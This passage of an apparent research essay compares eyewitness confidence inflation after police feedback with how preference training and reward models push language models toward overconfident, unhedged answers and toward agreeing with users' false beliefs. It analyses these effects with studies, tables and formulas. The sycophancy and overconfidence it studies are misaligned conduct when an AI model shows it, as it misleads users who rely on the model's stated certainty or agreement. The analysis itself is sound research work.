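Many of the correct picks were lucky guesses, which blurs the comparison. Bell and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates how often people recognised the culprit and how often they guessed. They then divided the chance of high confidence after negative feedback by the chance after praise. The ratio was 0.72 for responses based on recognition and 0.24 for picks based on guessing, so negative feedback led to high confidence less often than praise did, especially when people had guessed. The feedback came after the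 choice and so could not affect recognition, which the model estimated at 30% under both messages.

The AUROC in the table changes surprisingly little. Among people who had all received the same message, confidence ranked right picks above wrong ones nearly as well after praise as after criticism. Feedback mostly worsened calibration here, as with System C, whereas the 2002 correlations suggest that it also reduced discrimination. Differences in design could explain this. Bell and colleagues had no group without feedback, used three broad levels of confidence, and asked how confident people were now, not how confident they had been. It isn't irrational for people to let what most others answered influence their current confidence. The 2002 experiment is closer to what happens in a police station, so I don't think the newer figures show that feedback leaves discrimination intact.

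### Whether observers can still tell who is right

Jurors judge a witness's memory through testimony, and they rely heavily on how confident the witness sounds. Smalarz and Wells (2014), in *Post-identification feedback to eyewitnesses impairs evaluators' abilities to discriminate*, tested how feedback to witnesses affects jurors' judgments. Witnesses to a simulated crime made right or wrong identifications, received either confirming feedback or none, and then testified on video. The interviewer didn't know which witnesses were right or which had received feedback. Other people then watched the videos and decided which witnesses to believe.

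When the witnesses had heard no feedback, the viewers believed 70% of the accurate ones and 36% of the mistaken ones. When the witnesses had heard feedback, the viewers believed about 63% of each group, so they could no longer tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

In a follow-up by Smalarz, Norris and Wells, 84% of the witnesses who had heard feedback conceded under cross-examination that it might have influenced some or all of their answers. Viewers who watched them concede this were still as likely to believe the mistaken witnesses as the accurate ones.

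Feedback can wipe out an observer's ability to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, but it doesn't always do so. Smalarz later failed to reproduce the effect with 240 witnesses and 162 viewers. The viewers believed 64% of accurate witnesses and 44% of mistaken ones, and feedback did not significantly narrow the gap. It didn't even make witnesses more believable overall if they had answered no questions before testifying. Smalarz suggests two reasons. The witnesses in the 2014 study had answered written questions about their certainty straight after the feedback, which may have fixed the inflated answers in their minds. The later interviews were also longer and asked about details of the scene, which may have revived the witnesses' real memories or given viewers more information to judge by. Nobody had tested either explanation at that point.

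American law makes the problem worse. When the police have used a suggestive procedure, courts following two Supreme Court decisions of the 1970s ask whether the identification is reliable anyway. They judge this partly by how certain the witness is, how good a view they had and how closely they paid attention. Confirming feedback raises witnesses' own reports of all three, so a procedure that should count against the identification helps it pass the test.

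### Why a remark changes the memory

Wells and Bradfield propose that witnesses don't store a record of how certain they were or how good their view was. When asked, they work out an answer, using the feedback as a clue. A witness who is told they picked the right man concludes that they must have had a good view and been fairly certain. The idea resembles the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, in which people infer their own attitudes from how they have behaved when they have only weak inner evidence of those attitudes.

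The idea that witnesses infer their answers from the feedback explains two of the main findings. Their answers about view, attention and certainty rise together because all three are based on the same clue. Mistaken witnesses are more affected because they have less to weigh against the feedback, whereas an accurate witness can draw on the experience of having recognised a face.

The Selective Cue Integration Framework, which Charman and colleagues proposed in 2010, expands an earlier account that didn't by itself explain why confirming feedback has more effect than disconfirming feedback. In this framework, a witness first consults memory. If memory offers little, the witness looks for outside clues, readily accepts those that support the choice and finds fault with those that don't. The witness then considers whether the source of a supporting clue is trustworthy. Quinlivan and colleagues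 found evidence for this last step in the same year. Feedback no longer inflated witnesses' answers when they had reason to suspect the person who gave it.

The most direct test of the basic idea is to have witnesses think about their judgments before they hear the feedback. Wells and Bradfield (1999), in *Distortions in Eyewitnesses' Recollections*, did this with 156 people who had all made false identifications. The feedback had much less effect on those who first spent three minutes thinking privately about their certainty, their view and the attention they had paid. Thinking about the same things after the feedback did not reduce its effect in this way. If witnesses were simply trying to agree with the experimenter, the order should not have mattered so much.

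The two-day experiment fits the theory less neatly. Wells and colleagues had expected a delay before the feedback to weaken its effect, as three minutes of private thought had, because witnesses would have plenty of time to reflect. The delay did not weaken it, perhaps because people rarely think about how certain they were unless someone asks them to. But the researchers also saw reasons to predict the opposite, that feedback would become more powerful as the original memory faded, and that did not happen either. Since the theory could accommodate either result, finding neither does little to support it.

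Witnesses are poor judges of whether feedback has influenced them. When Wells and colleagues asked the students who had heard confirming feedback whether it had influenced their answer about certainty, 65% said no. These students still remembered being 67% certain on average, compared with 41% for students who had heard disconfirming feedback and also denied any influence. That 26-point gap was nearly as large as the 29-point gap among students who admitted an influence. Students were more likely to report an influence from disconfirming feedback, even though it had no significant effect on their certainty.

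### The limits of asking first

A confidence statement taken before any feedback gives the court a record, and it may also help the witness resist later influence. Quinlivan and colleagues found in 2009 that witnesses who had stated their certainty before hearing feedback were less affected by it at first, but a week later the usual inflation of certainty had returned. They had probably forgotten their own judgment faster than they forgot being told they were right.

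In a stronger version, Smalarz had witnesses answer a series of questions aloud, on video, before they heard any feedback. Viewers who saw only the later testimony believed 45% of the witnesses who had heard no feedback and 65% of those who had. The earlier interview may have reduced the harm from feedback, but it did not eliminate it.

Witnesses can misremember how confident they were even after giving a good first statement. Greenspan studied this in two experiments with 907 participants in total, published with Elizabeth Loftus in 2020. Participants watched a mock crime online, chose from a lineup under pristine conditions and stated their confidence immediately. A week later, some received a false reminder that put their original confidence 20 points too high or too low, and almost none of them noticed the error. Those given the higher figure later remembered being more confident and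 having a better view, while the memories of those given the lower figure shifted in the opposite direction.

An officer could easily make this mistake without meaning to. In a 2011 study by MacLean and colleagues, volunteers playing investigators used their own words to interview mock witnesses. More than half asked about confidence in a leading way, for instance by saying "so you are pretty confident in the choice you made?"

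Greenspan and Loftus also gave some participants ordinary confirming feedback after the week. The feedback raised their remembered confidence above what they had reported, even though the lineup was pristine and they had stated their confidence immediately. More surprisingly, participants in the control group, who received no feedback, also remembered being more confident than they had reported. Time alone, or whatever people do with a memory during a week, can raise confidence. Other researchers have found that confidence also rises after repeated questioning and after a warning to prepare for cross-examination. A before-and-after comparison will therefore exaggerate the effect of feedback unless it includes a group that receives none.

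The written statement is still valuable because it stays the same when the witness's confidence changes. It is less clear whether jurors use it properly. Some experiments have found that jurors trust a witness less after learning that the witness's confidence has grown, but are more forgiving if the witness gives a plausible reason, such as having been nervous at the lineup.

### Five marks of the effect

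These experiments suggest five things to look for in a language model that has received approval for its answers, whether during training or from a user. The rise in confidence and the changes in related reports are very well established. The claim that witnesses don't notice the influence is less certain, because their answers depend on how they are asked. On a questionnaire, 35% admitted that the feedback had influenced them, while 84% conceded under cross-examination that it might have.

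- *Confidence rises without new evidence from memory.* A model would show this if its confidence went up on questions where its accuracy did not. The comparison has to include the same model without the approval, for the reason that Greenspan and Loftus's control group makes plain.
- *Confidence rises more for errors.* The average confidence of a model's wrong answers would move closer to that of its right ones. High-confidence errors would multiply, and a fall in AUROC would show that some of the information in its confidence had gone.
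- *The memory of earlier confidence changes.* A model that had given 60% would report a higher figure when asked how confident it had been. This makes sense only where the model has an earlier answer to report on, as in a long conversation. A change in its parameters during training leaves it no such memory to distort.
- *The witness does not notice the influence.* A model's explanation of its confidence would leave out the approval, or deny that it mattered, even though removing the approval lowered the confidence.
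- *Related reports change too.* Along with higher confidence, a model would give a better account of how it reached the answer, for example by describing the question as easier or its evidence as stronger. Witnesses do this with their view of the culprit, which no remark made afterwards could have improved.

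## Four views of whether preference training does the same to models

Preference training is also a form of approval, given to many thousands of answers, and it often produces assistants that are worse calibrated than their base models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two charts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report that show an example. The base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely follows its accuracy, but after reinforcement learning it no longer does. Researchers broadly accept this pattern but disagree about its cause and about how much of the lost calibration can be recovered.

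Most of these researchers aren't thinking about eyewitnesses, and the comparisons with lineups in the four views below are additions to their arguments. The views overlap, and some papers support more than one.

### Approval rewards confidence itself

Suppose a rater has to choose between two answers that they can't check. One begins "I'm not entirely sure, but" and the other simply states the answer. If raters tend to pick the firmer one, the reward model will learn to do the same, because developers usually train it to minimise

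$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr)$$

where *R* is the reward model's score, *x* is the question, *y*<sub>c</sub> is the answer the rater chose, *y*<sub>r</sub> is the one they rejected, and σ turns any number into a probability. Only the rater's choice enters the formula. A firm tone that sways the choice therefore earns reward on wrong answers as well as right ones, and the assistant learns to sound sure of both. On this view the rater does to the model roughly what an approving officer does to a witness.

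*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces overconfidence to reward models that favour high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a related bias against hedging in newer reward models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) offers a variant in which raters dislike hedges but don't especially like declarations of certainty. A model trained on such choices would drop "I'm not sure" without necessarily adding "I'm certain". It may be no safer than a model that declares certainty, since people in the paper's experiments relied on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones.

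In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) takes the strongest position and argues that training for user satisfaction makes a model indifferent to truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this indifference bullshit and distinguished it from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. Good calibration wouldn't fix the problem, because a model that is 70% sure and right 70% of the time still misleads people if every answer reads "The answer is X". But preference training can inflate a model's confidence without making it indifferent to truth. Raters do catch some errors, so correct answers earn some reward for being correct, and confidence only has to earn some extra reward.

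Even if that extra reward is the same for every answer, it can raise confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones. Under the usual penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model, a model that gets a fixed bonus for saying "certain" does best by multiplying its odds of saying it by a constant. If a model has a 60% chance of saying "certain" when it is right and a 20% chance when it is wrong, and otherwise says "unsure", a constant of 10 raises the odds from 1.5 to 15 for right answers and from 0.25 to 2.5 for wrong ones. The model then says "certain" with 94% of its right answers and 71% of its wrong ones, and its AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.61. Praise also raised confidence more in mistaken witnesses than in accurate ones.

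If this view is correct, reward models should score the same wrong answer higher when it sounds more confident. High-confidence errors should become more common during preference training, and stated confidence should become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Correcting the reward model, as Leng and colleagues set out to do, should prevent much of this.

### Training only stretches the scale

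In the example, the model's probability of saying "certain" is still higher for right answers, and dividing the odds by 10 recovers the original figures. Someone who could read that probability, and not just the word the model chose, would therefore lose no information. A more optimistic view holds that preference training generally works like this, exaggerating confidence but leaving the information in it.

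A language model gives each possible token *i* a raw score *z*<sub>i</sub> and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose training has in effect multiplied every score by 2.5. On questions with two options, a confidence of 60% becomes 73%, 70% becomes 89% and 90% becomes 99.6%. All three are too high, but their order is unchanged, and setting *T* to 2.5 restores the original numbers.

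The value comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which reports that this one adjustment largely repaired a preference-trained assistant's calibration on several tasks. The paper describes this as a quick experiment and warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could repair. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives the view some newer support. Confidence in the five open models it tested was poorly calibrated but still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

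A model damaged in this way is like System C. The closest match among the witness experiments is the one by Bell and colleagues, where praise hardly changed the AUROC.

The view predicts that AUROC will be about the same before and after preference training, and that a temperature fitted on one set of questions will also work on others. It applies most naturally to token probabilities, because a model that writes "95%" after every answer is like System B. Preference training may also harm token probabilities and stated confidence differently, since *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the stated confidence of preference-trained models was often better calibrated than their token probabilities.

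### The damage comes from somewhere else

Other researchers agree that models' confidence doesn't match their accuracy but don't think approval is the main reason. They blame imitation, rewards for correct answers, or the tests that developers use to compare models.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute most of the miscalibration to "instruction tuning", and cite earlier work that blames both instruction tuning and machine-written training data. They use the term for everything done between the base model and the released assistant, so their comparison can't separate the effects of imitation from those of preference training. It is still reasonable to suspect imitation, because example answers usually come from people or models that know the answer and write as if they do. An assistant that copies them may use the same assured tone on questions it knows little about.

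Xie, Liu and Yao argue the reverse, that imitation should improve calibration. A model that learns by predicting example answers does best when its probabilities match how often each answer appears. If 70% of the examples for a kind of question give answer A, the model should give A a probability of 70%. The argument depends on the examples representing the real spread of answers. A collection of polished replies, one to each question, doesn't reflect the gaps in the model's knowledge, so both sides could be right about different training data.

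Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, attribute overconfidence to both training stages. They argue that supervised fine-tuning narrows the range of answers to which the model gives substantial probability, and preference training then widens the gap between its most probable answer and the rest. The DPO formula doesn't limit this, because widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers always improves the training score a little.

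Rewards can inflate confidence even if the grader never makes a mistake and doesn't favour confident language. Suppose that on some type of question answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that gives A and B in those proportions is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always gives A is right 60% of the time. Training on correctness alone therefore pushes the model's probability of giving A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfident models among the schemes it compared. Alternatively, the model can state a confidence *c* and be penalised by the square of the difference between *c* and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). The average penalty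 for answer A is then lowest when *c* is 0.6.

The same pressure exists when the reward comes from a person's approval. Preference training could therefore damage confidence even if raters cared only about correctness. Finding the damage after preference training wouldn't by itself show that approval of confident wording caused it.

Kalai and colleagues look at the tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores better on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know", as long as the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level, for example 90%. At that level, a right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and an error would lose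 nine. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1).

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares models to students who bluff in exams. The closest equivalent in a lineup would be an officer who treats "none of these" as a failure, which distorts the test before anyone has praised the witness.

These explanations imply that overconfidence should appear before preference training, or in models that never received it. Better raters would then do little to reduce it, and rewards that score confidence against correctness would be much more effective.

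### Two different kinds of feedback

It is also possible to reject the comparison itself. The researchers cited below supply parts of this argument without making it themselves.

An officer's remark concerns one answer the witness has already given, so it can't make that answer more accurate. Its best-documented effect is to change how sure the witness remembers having been. Preference training changes a model's parameters, and so changes how it will answer thousands of questions that no rater has seen. It leaves the model no memory of earlier confidence to distort, so the central finding of the witness experiments has no direct counterpart in training.

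The feedback also differs in how informative it is. Researchers usually praised witnesses at random, so the praise carried no information about who was right, whereas a rater's preference often carries some information about which answer is right. If raters choose a right answer over a wrong one 70% of the time, each choice multiplies the odds that the chosen answer is right by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. For random praise the factor is 1. A model trained on informative choices can become more accurate as well as more confident, in which case some of the extra confidence is justified. Although Kalai and colleagues criticize the tests, they credit preference training with reducing some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

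People can benefit from informative feedback too. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who received feedback on their judgments were justified in their confidence when they rated it highest, while those who received none made the most errors when they were most confident. Preference training may resemble this kind of practice more than it resembles a remark to a witness after a lineup.

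A closer parallel to the officer's remark is a user who writes "Yes, that's right" beneath a model's answer. The remark concerns a single answer and doesn't change the model's parameters. The model can also be asked how confident it was before the remark. In a similar setup, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*) had models choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then showed them advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, that agreed, disagreed or was left blank.

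Stating the adviser's accuracy makes it possible to calculate how much confidence should change. By Bayes' rule, a model that is 60% sure and learns that an adviser with 70% accuracy agrees should become 78% sure. Only a larger rise would resemble the inflation seen in witnesses. Kumaran and colleagues compare their results with choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to favour an option because they have already chosen it, rather than with police feedback. Criticism may also affect confidence, since *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that corrective feedback in a conversation lowered stated confidence whether or not the model had been right.

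The contrast between one answer and thousands is imperfect. Palmer, Brewer and Weber found that feedback after one lineup can influence how a witness responds to the next (*Postidentification Feedback Affects Subsequent Eyewitness Identification Performance*). Brewer, Sauer and colleagues found that telling witnesses they were wrong about one culprit can make them worse at identifying another (*Eyewitness identifications of multiple culprits*, 2021).

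A more serious problem is that a preference can both carry information about correctness and reward confidence. For example, training might make a model 5 points more accurate and 20 points more confident. The difference between preference training and lineup feedback is a good reason not to predict the effects of training from lineup experiments, but it doesn't show that approval has no effect on a model's confidence.

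### The questions that divide the views

Four questions separate these positions, though not every view has an answer to every question.

| | Approval rewards confidence | Training stretches the scale | The damage comes from elsewhere | The feedback differs in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the preference signal reward confidence itself? | Yes, on right and wrong answers alike | It need not; any strong reward could stretch the scale | Too little to be the main cause | Perhaps, mixed with information about correctness |
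| Which training stage does the damage? | Preference training | Mainly reinforcement learning, including preference training | Imitation or training on checkable answers, with tests encouraging guesses throughout | It depends on how informative the feedback is at each stage |
| Does discrimination survive? | Only partly, because errors gain most | Yes | It depends on the cause | It could improve where raters can check answers |
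| What does a user's agreement do? | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | It may raise confidence in that answer more than the evidence justifies, as praise does for a witness |

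## Whether raters and reward models favour confident answers

Preference training can reward confidence only if confident answers win comparisons or get higher scores. A preference for confident answers could come from the people who compare answers, the reward model that learns from their choices, or an AI judge used in place of people. The evidence is strong for reward models and AI judges but limited for people.

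### The same answer with a random confidence rating

The first clear demonstration came from Leng and colleagues, who tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts each paired with a better answer ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). They added an instruction to end each answer with a confidence rating from 0 to 10, then attached random ratings that were either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). For example, one rejected answer explains how to detail a car and ends with "Confidence: 2".

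They compared the answers in four ways:

- *Answers only:* the chosen answer against the rejected one, with no ratings.
- *Reversed confidence:* the chosen answer with a low rating against the rejected answer with a high one.
- *Chosen answer twice:* the same good answer with a high rating and with a low one.
- *Rejected answer twice:* the same bad answer with a high rating and with a low one.

Without confidence ratings, the reward models usually scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. When the rejected answer had a high confidence rating and the chosen answer a low one, the rejected answer won much more often. When the same answer appeared twice with different ratings, the version with the high rating tended to win, even if the answer was bad. A good reward model would score a bad answer higher when it has a low confidence rating.

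In their main test, Leng and colleagues used one separate reward model and one model trained with DPO. The DPO model's implicit score for an answer is how much training raised that answer's probability. They then tested several more models and found the same bias in all of them, though its size varied. The bias was weaker, but still present, when they removed the instruction to give a rating.

None of the four comparisons tests an answer with a confidence rating against one without, so they can't show whether high ratings gain reward or low ratings lose it. The reward models probably didn't learn the bias directly from raters' choices, because preference datasets rarely contain confidence ratings. They may have generalised from a dislike of hedging, or from some other link between high numbers and good answers.

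### Newer reward models and AI judges

Fein and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with five reward models, four of them close to the best available. They expressed confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" because some reward models favoured particular numbers on a rating scale. They then checked whether the word that scored highest for each question expressed more confidence when the reward model had picked the right answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the worst, so the scores for confidence carried only a little information about correctness.

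Their other test is closer to how chatbots really write. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions, including mathematics and general knowledge. Ideally a plain right answer would score highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, with a plain wrong answer last. The averages over the four sets look quite different:

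| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Right answer beats wrong answer, both plain | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 76% | 53% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 75% | 52% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 73% | 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 59% | 28% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 34% | 50% | 40% |

Adding a hedge to the right answer cut the reward models' accuracy by about 23 percentage points on average. Three of the five models scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one more than half the time. The older DeBERTa model had the smallest drop, but it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones even without the hedge.

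The penalty for hedging mostly applies whether or not the reward model gets the question right itself. On the general-knowledge questions that Skywork-Llama-8B got wrong, it still scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version 99% of the time. The one exception among the twenty combinations of model and question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B on trivia-style questions with plausible wrong options, where it scored the hedged version of the wrong answer above the plain version 63% of the time. It also scored the plain version of the right answer higher on most questions it got right, and the hedged version higher on most questions it got wrong. Reward models can evidently learn something like the ideal ordering, but this one did so on only one of the four question sets.

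AI judges show a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language models as judges, asking them to mark responses as correct or incorrect. Each question came with a reference answer, so the models could judge the response without relying on its tone. GPT-4o accepted 93% of the correct responses from one source when they were plain, but only 74% when they contained a hedge. For the much smaller Llama-3-8B, the figure fell from 95% to 48%. Only GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of these responses when they were hedged.

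Most judges accepted plain responses most often, responses with emphatic phrases such as "I am confident that" slightly less often, and hedged responses least often. Zhou and colleagues found the same order when they gave the DeBERTa reward model short replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. These results favour the variant of the approval view in which hedging lowers reward but emphasis doesn't raise it.

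The penalty for hedging can also change which system is rated higher. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o won 59% of comparisons with the weaker GPT-3.5. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, it won 23%. A developer who relied on that judge would have a reason to train the model to hedge less.

### What people choose

Zhou and colleagues also searched four datasets behind the DeBERTa reward model for hedges and emphatic phrases. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, plain texts won 9% more often than hedged ones. They therefore won about 52% of these comparisons if the 9% is a ratio, or about 55% if it is a difference in percentage points.

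The preference for confident answers is real but small, and the study can't show that hedging caused it. People hedge when they know less, and models do too, at least sometimes, so a rater who rejects a hedged answer may be rejecting a worse answer. One of the four datasets consists of synthetic comparisons, so it is weaker evidence about what people prefer.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to an experiment. They had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers themselves also checked 300 examples for each type of error.

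The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers' own checks found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run either way, since good answers may sound more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did.

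A small test in the study of AI judges suggests that people don't always penalise hedges. Nine people used reference answers to mark responses as right or wrong, with 100 responses in each of three versions (plain, emphatic and hedged). They were 87.3% accurate on both plain and emphatic responses and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. They may have differed from the crowdworkers because they could check an answer like "I'm not sure, but it's 53" against the reference answer, and so had no reason to consider the hedge.

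However, the task also differed, because marking an answer as correct isn't the same as choosing the answer one prefers. A reader can reasonably find a hedged answer less useful even when it is right. None of these studies gave raters the same uncheckable answer in two tones and asked which was better. That would be the direct equivalent of Leng and colleagues' test. Without it, the size of the human preference is largely a guess.

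Reward models may also exaggerate people's preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add one surface feature at a time, such as jargon, extra length or vagueness. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Yet the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the rewritten pairs that tested jargon. The five features' average correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Confidence wasn't one of the features, but a reward model could exaggerate a slight dislike of hedging in the same way.

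### A weak preference for agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) gives some reason to doubt that human preferences cause models' undesirable behaviour. The study examined sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong, in three sets of human preference data. An AI grader scored how far each answer supported the user's claim, from a strong challenge to explicit agreement. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test examples. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer supported the user's claim more than the other answer did, minus the share in which it supported the claim less.

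| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

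Ties are the most common result in all three datasets, and raters' preference for agreement is often strongest when the user was right. Raters who prefer an answer that supports a valid claim aren't teaching the model to flatter. The Chatbot Arena results are less reassuring because they show a 23.4-point gap in favour of agreement on invalid moral and interpersonal claims.

The datasets differ in who did the rating. Chatbot Arena's votes come from visitors to a public website, HH-RLHF's ratings from crowdworkers, and Community Alignment's from people recruited in five countries for a study of differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of raters affect how much people reward agreement. If the same is true of confidence, no single figure for how much people prefer confident answers would describe every developer's data.

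The study measures only agreement, though, which is different from confidence. A flat "No, that's wrong" is very confident but gets the lowest agreement score, while "You may well be right, though I'm not certain" is agreeable but hesitant. A weak preference for agreement is therefore compatible with a strong preference for confidence, or with none. The study does weaken the general assumption that raters reward whatever is pleasant to read, which makes direct evidence on confidence more important.

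### How a small preference becomes a strong habit

A weak preference among raters can still have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose a model can give the same answer in a confident or a hedged version, and raters choose the confident version with probability *p*. A reward model trained with the formula given earlier, and fitted exactly to the raters' choices, gives the confident version an advantage of

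$$R_{\text{conf}} - R_{\text{hedged}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When raters choose the confident version 55% of the time, this is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

Training then adjusts *q*, the model's probability of giving the confident version. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original probability *q*<sub>0</sub>, training maximises

$$q\,R_{\text{conf}} + (1-q)\,R_{\text{hedged}} - \lambda\left[q\ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}\right]$$

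The expression in square brackets, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives the best value:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\,e^{(R_{\text{conf}}-R_{\text{hedged}})/\lambda} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Training multiplies the model's original odds of giving the confident version by the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to the power 1/λ, where λ is the penalty weight. When λ is 0.1, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power. The last column below shows the result for a model that originally gave the confident version 20% of the time.

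| Raters choose the confident version | Reward advantage | Odds multiplied by | Confident versions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 94% |
| 70% | 0.85 | about 4,800 | 99.9% |

If raters prefer confident answers even slightly, say 55% of the time, training can turn a model that usually hedges into one that usually doesn't. A preference of only about 56% would be enough to multiply the odds of saying "certain" by 10, as in the earlier example. The penalty weight matters just as much, since with a weight of 1, a 55% preference would multiply the odds by only 1.2.

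By the same arithmetic, if raters choose a right answer over a wrong one 70% of the time, training also multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 4,800. Training is most likely to make confident errors more common when a reward model penalises hedging more than it rewards being right, as reward models often did in Fein and colleagues' tests.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive this result for any behaviour. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with a reward model.) They study agreement with users' false beliefs. In their experiments, agreement often earned a higher reward, and optimisation changed behaviour in every set-up they tried. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same premise, that reward models learn raters' biases and training then amplifies them.

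The amplification can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues also analyse best-of-*N*, in which the model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are confident, all its answers are otherwise equally good, and the reward model always scores confident ones slightly higher. With ten answers, at least one is confident 89% of the time, so the system gives a confident answer 89% of the time, however small the scoring advantage.

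By this reasoning, even the "weak" gaps in the Meta study could matter. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one in about 59% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, excluding ties. At face value, that preference would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35 at a penalty weight of 0.1. But the compared answers differ in many ways, and some of the preference may be for other qualities that tend to accompany agreement. The same caution applies to Zhou and colleagues' finding that plain texts were preferred over hedged ones 52% to 55% of the time.

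### Why real training falls short of the formula

The formula assumes a fully optimised model and an exactly fitted reward. Real training meets neither condition.

Developers stop training long before a model reaches the theoretical optimum. Leng and colleagues, for instance, made a single pass through about 20,000 prompts. A model also can't adjust its tone separately for every question, because the same parameters produce all its answers. The change over a limited run can therefore be modest. In the Meta study, researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was only about 3 percentage points higher than with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to encourage agreement, so typical instructions might well have a smaller effect.

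A reward model trained on few hedged answers may barely learn the raters' preference, or it may learn a much stronger one. If the DeBERTa model's scores follow the usual formula, its gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, far above the 52% to 55% in its training data. Those replies were very short, and on the full sentences that Fein and colleagues used, the same model scored the hedged wrong answer higher about a third of the time. The advantage evidently depends heavily on wording and context, whereas the formula has it as a constant.

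The effect of training also depends on the original model. If the model almost never hedges, training has little hedging to remove. If its answers vary widely in quality, a few confident answers with exceptionally high scores can make it more confident, even when confident answers score no better on average. Shapira and colleagues show that this can happen under strong optimisation, so comparing average rewards isn't always enough to predict whether a model will become more or less confident.

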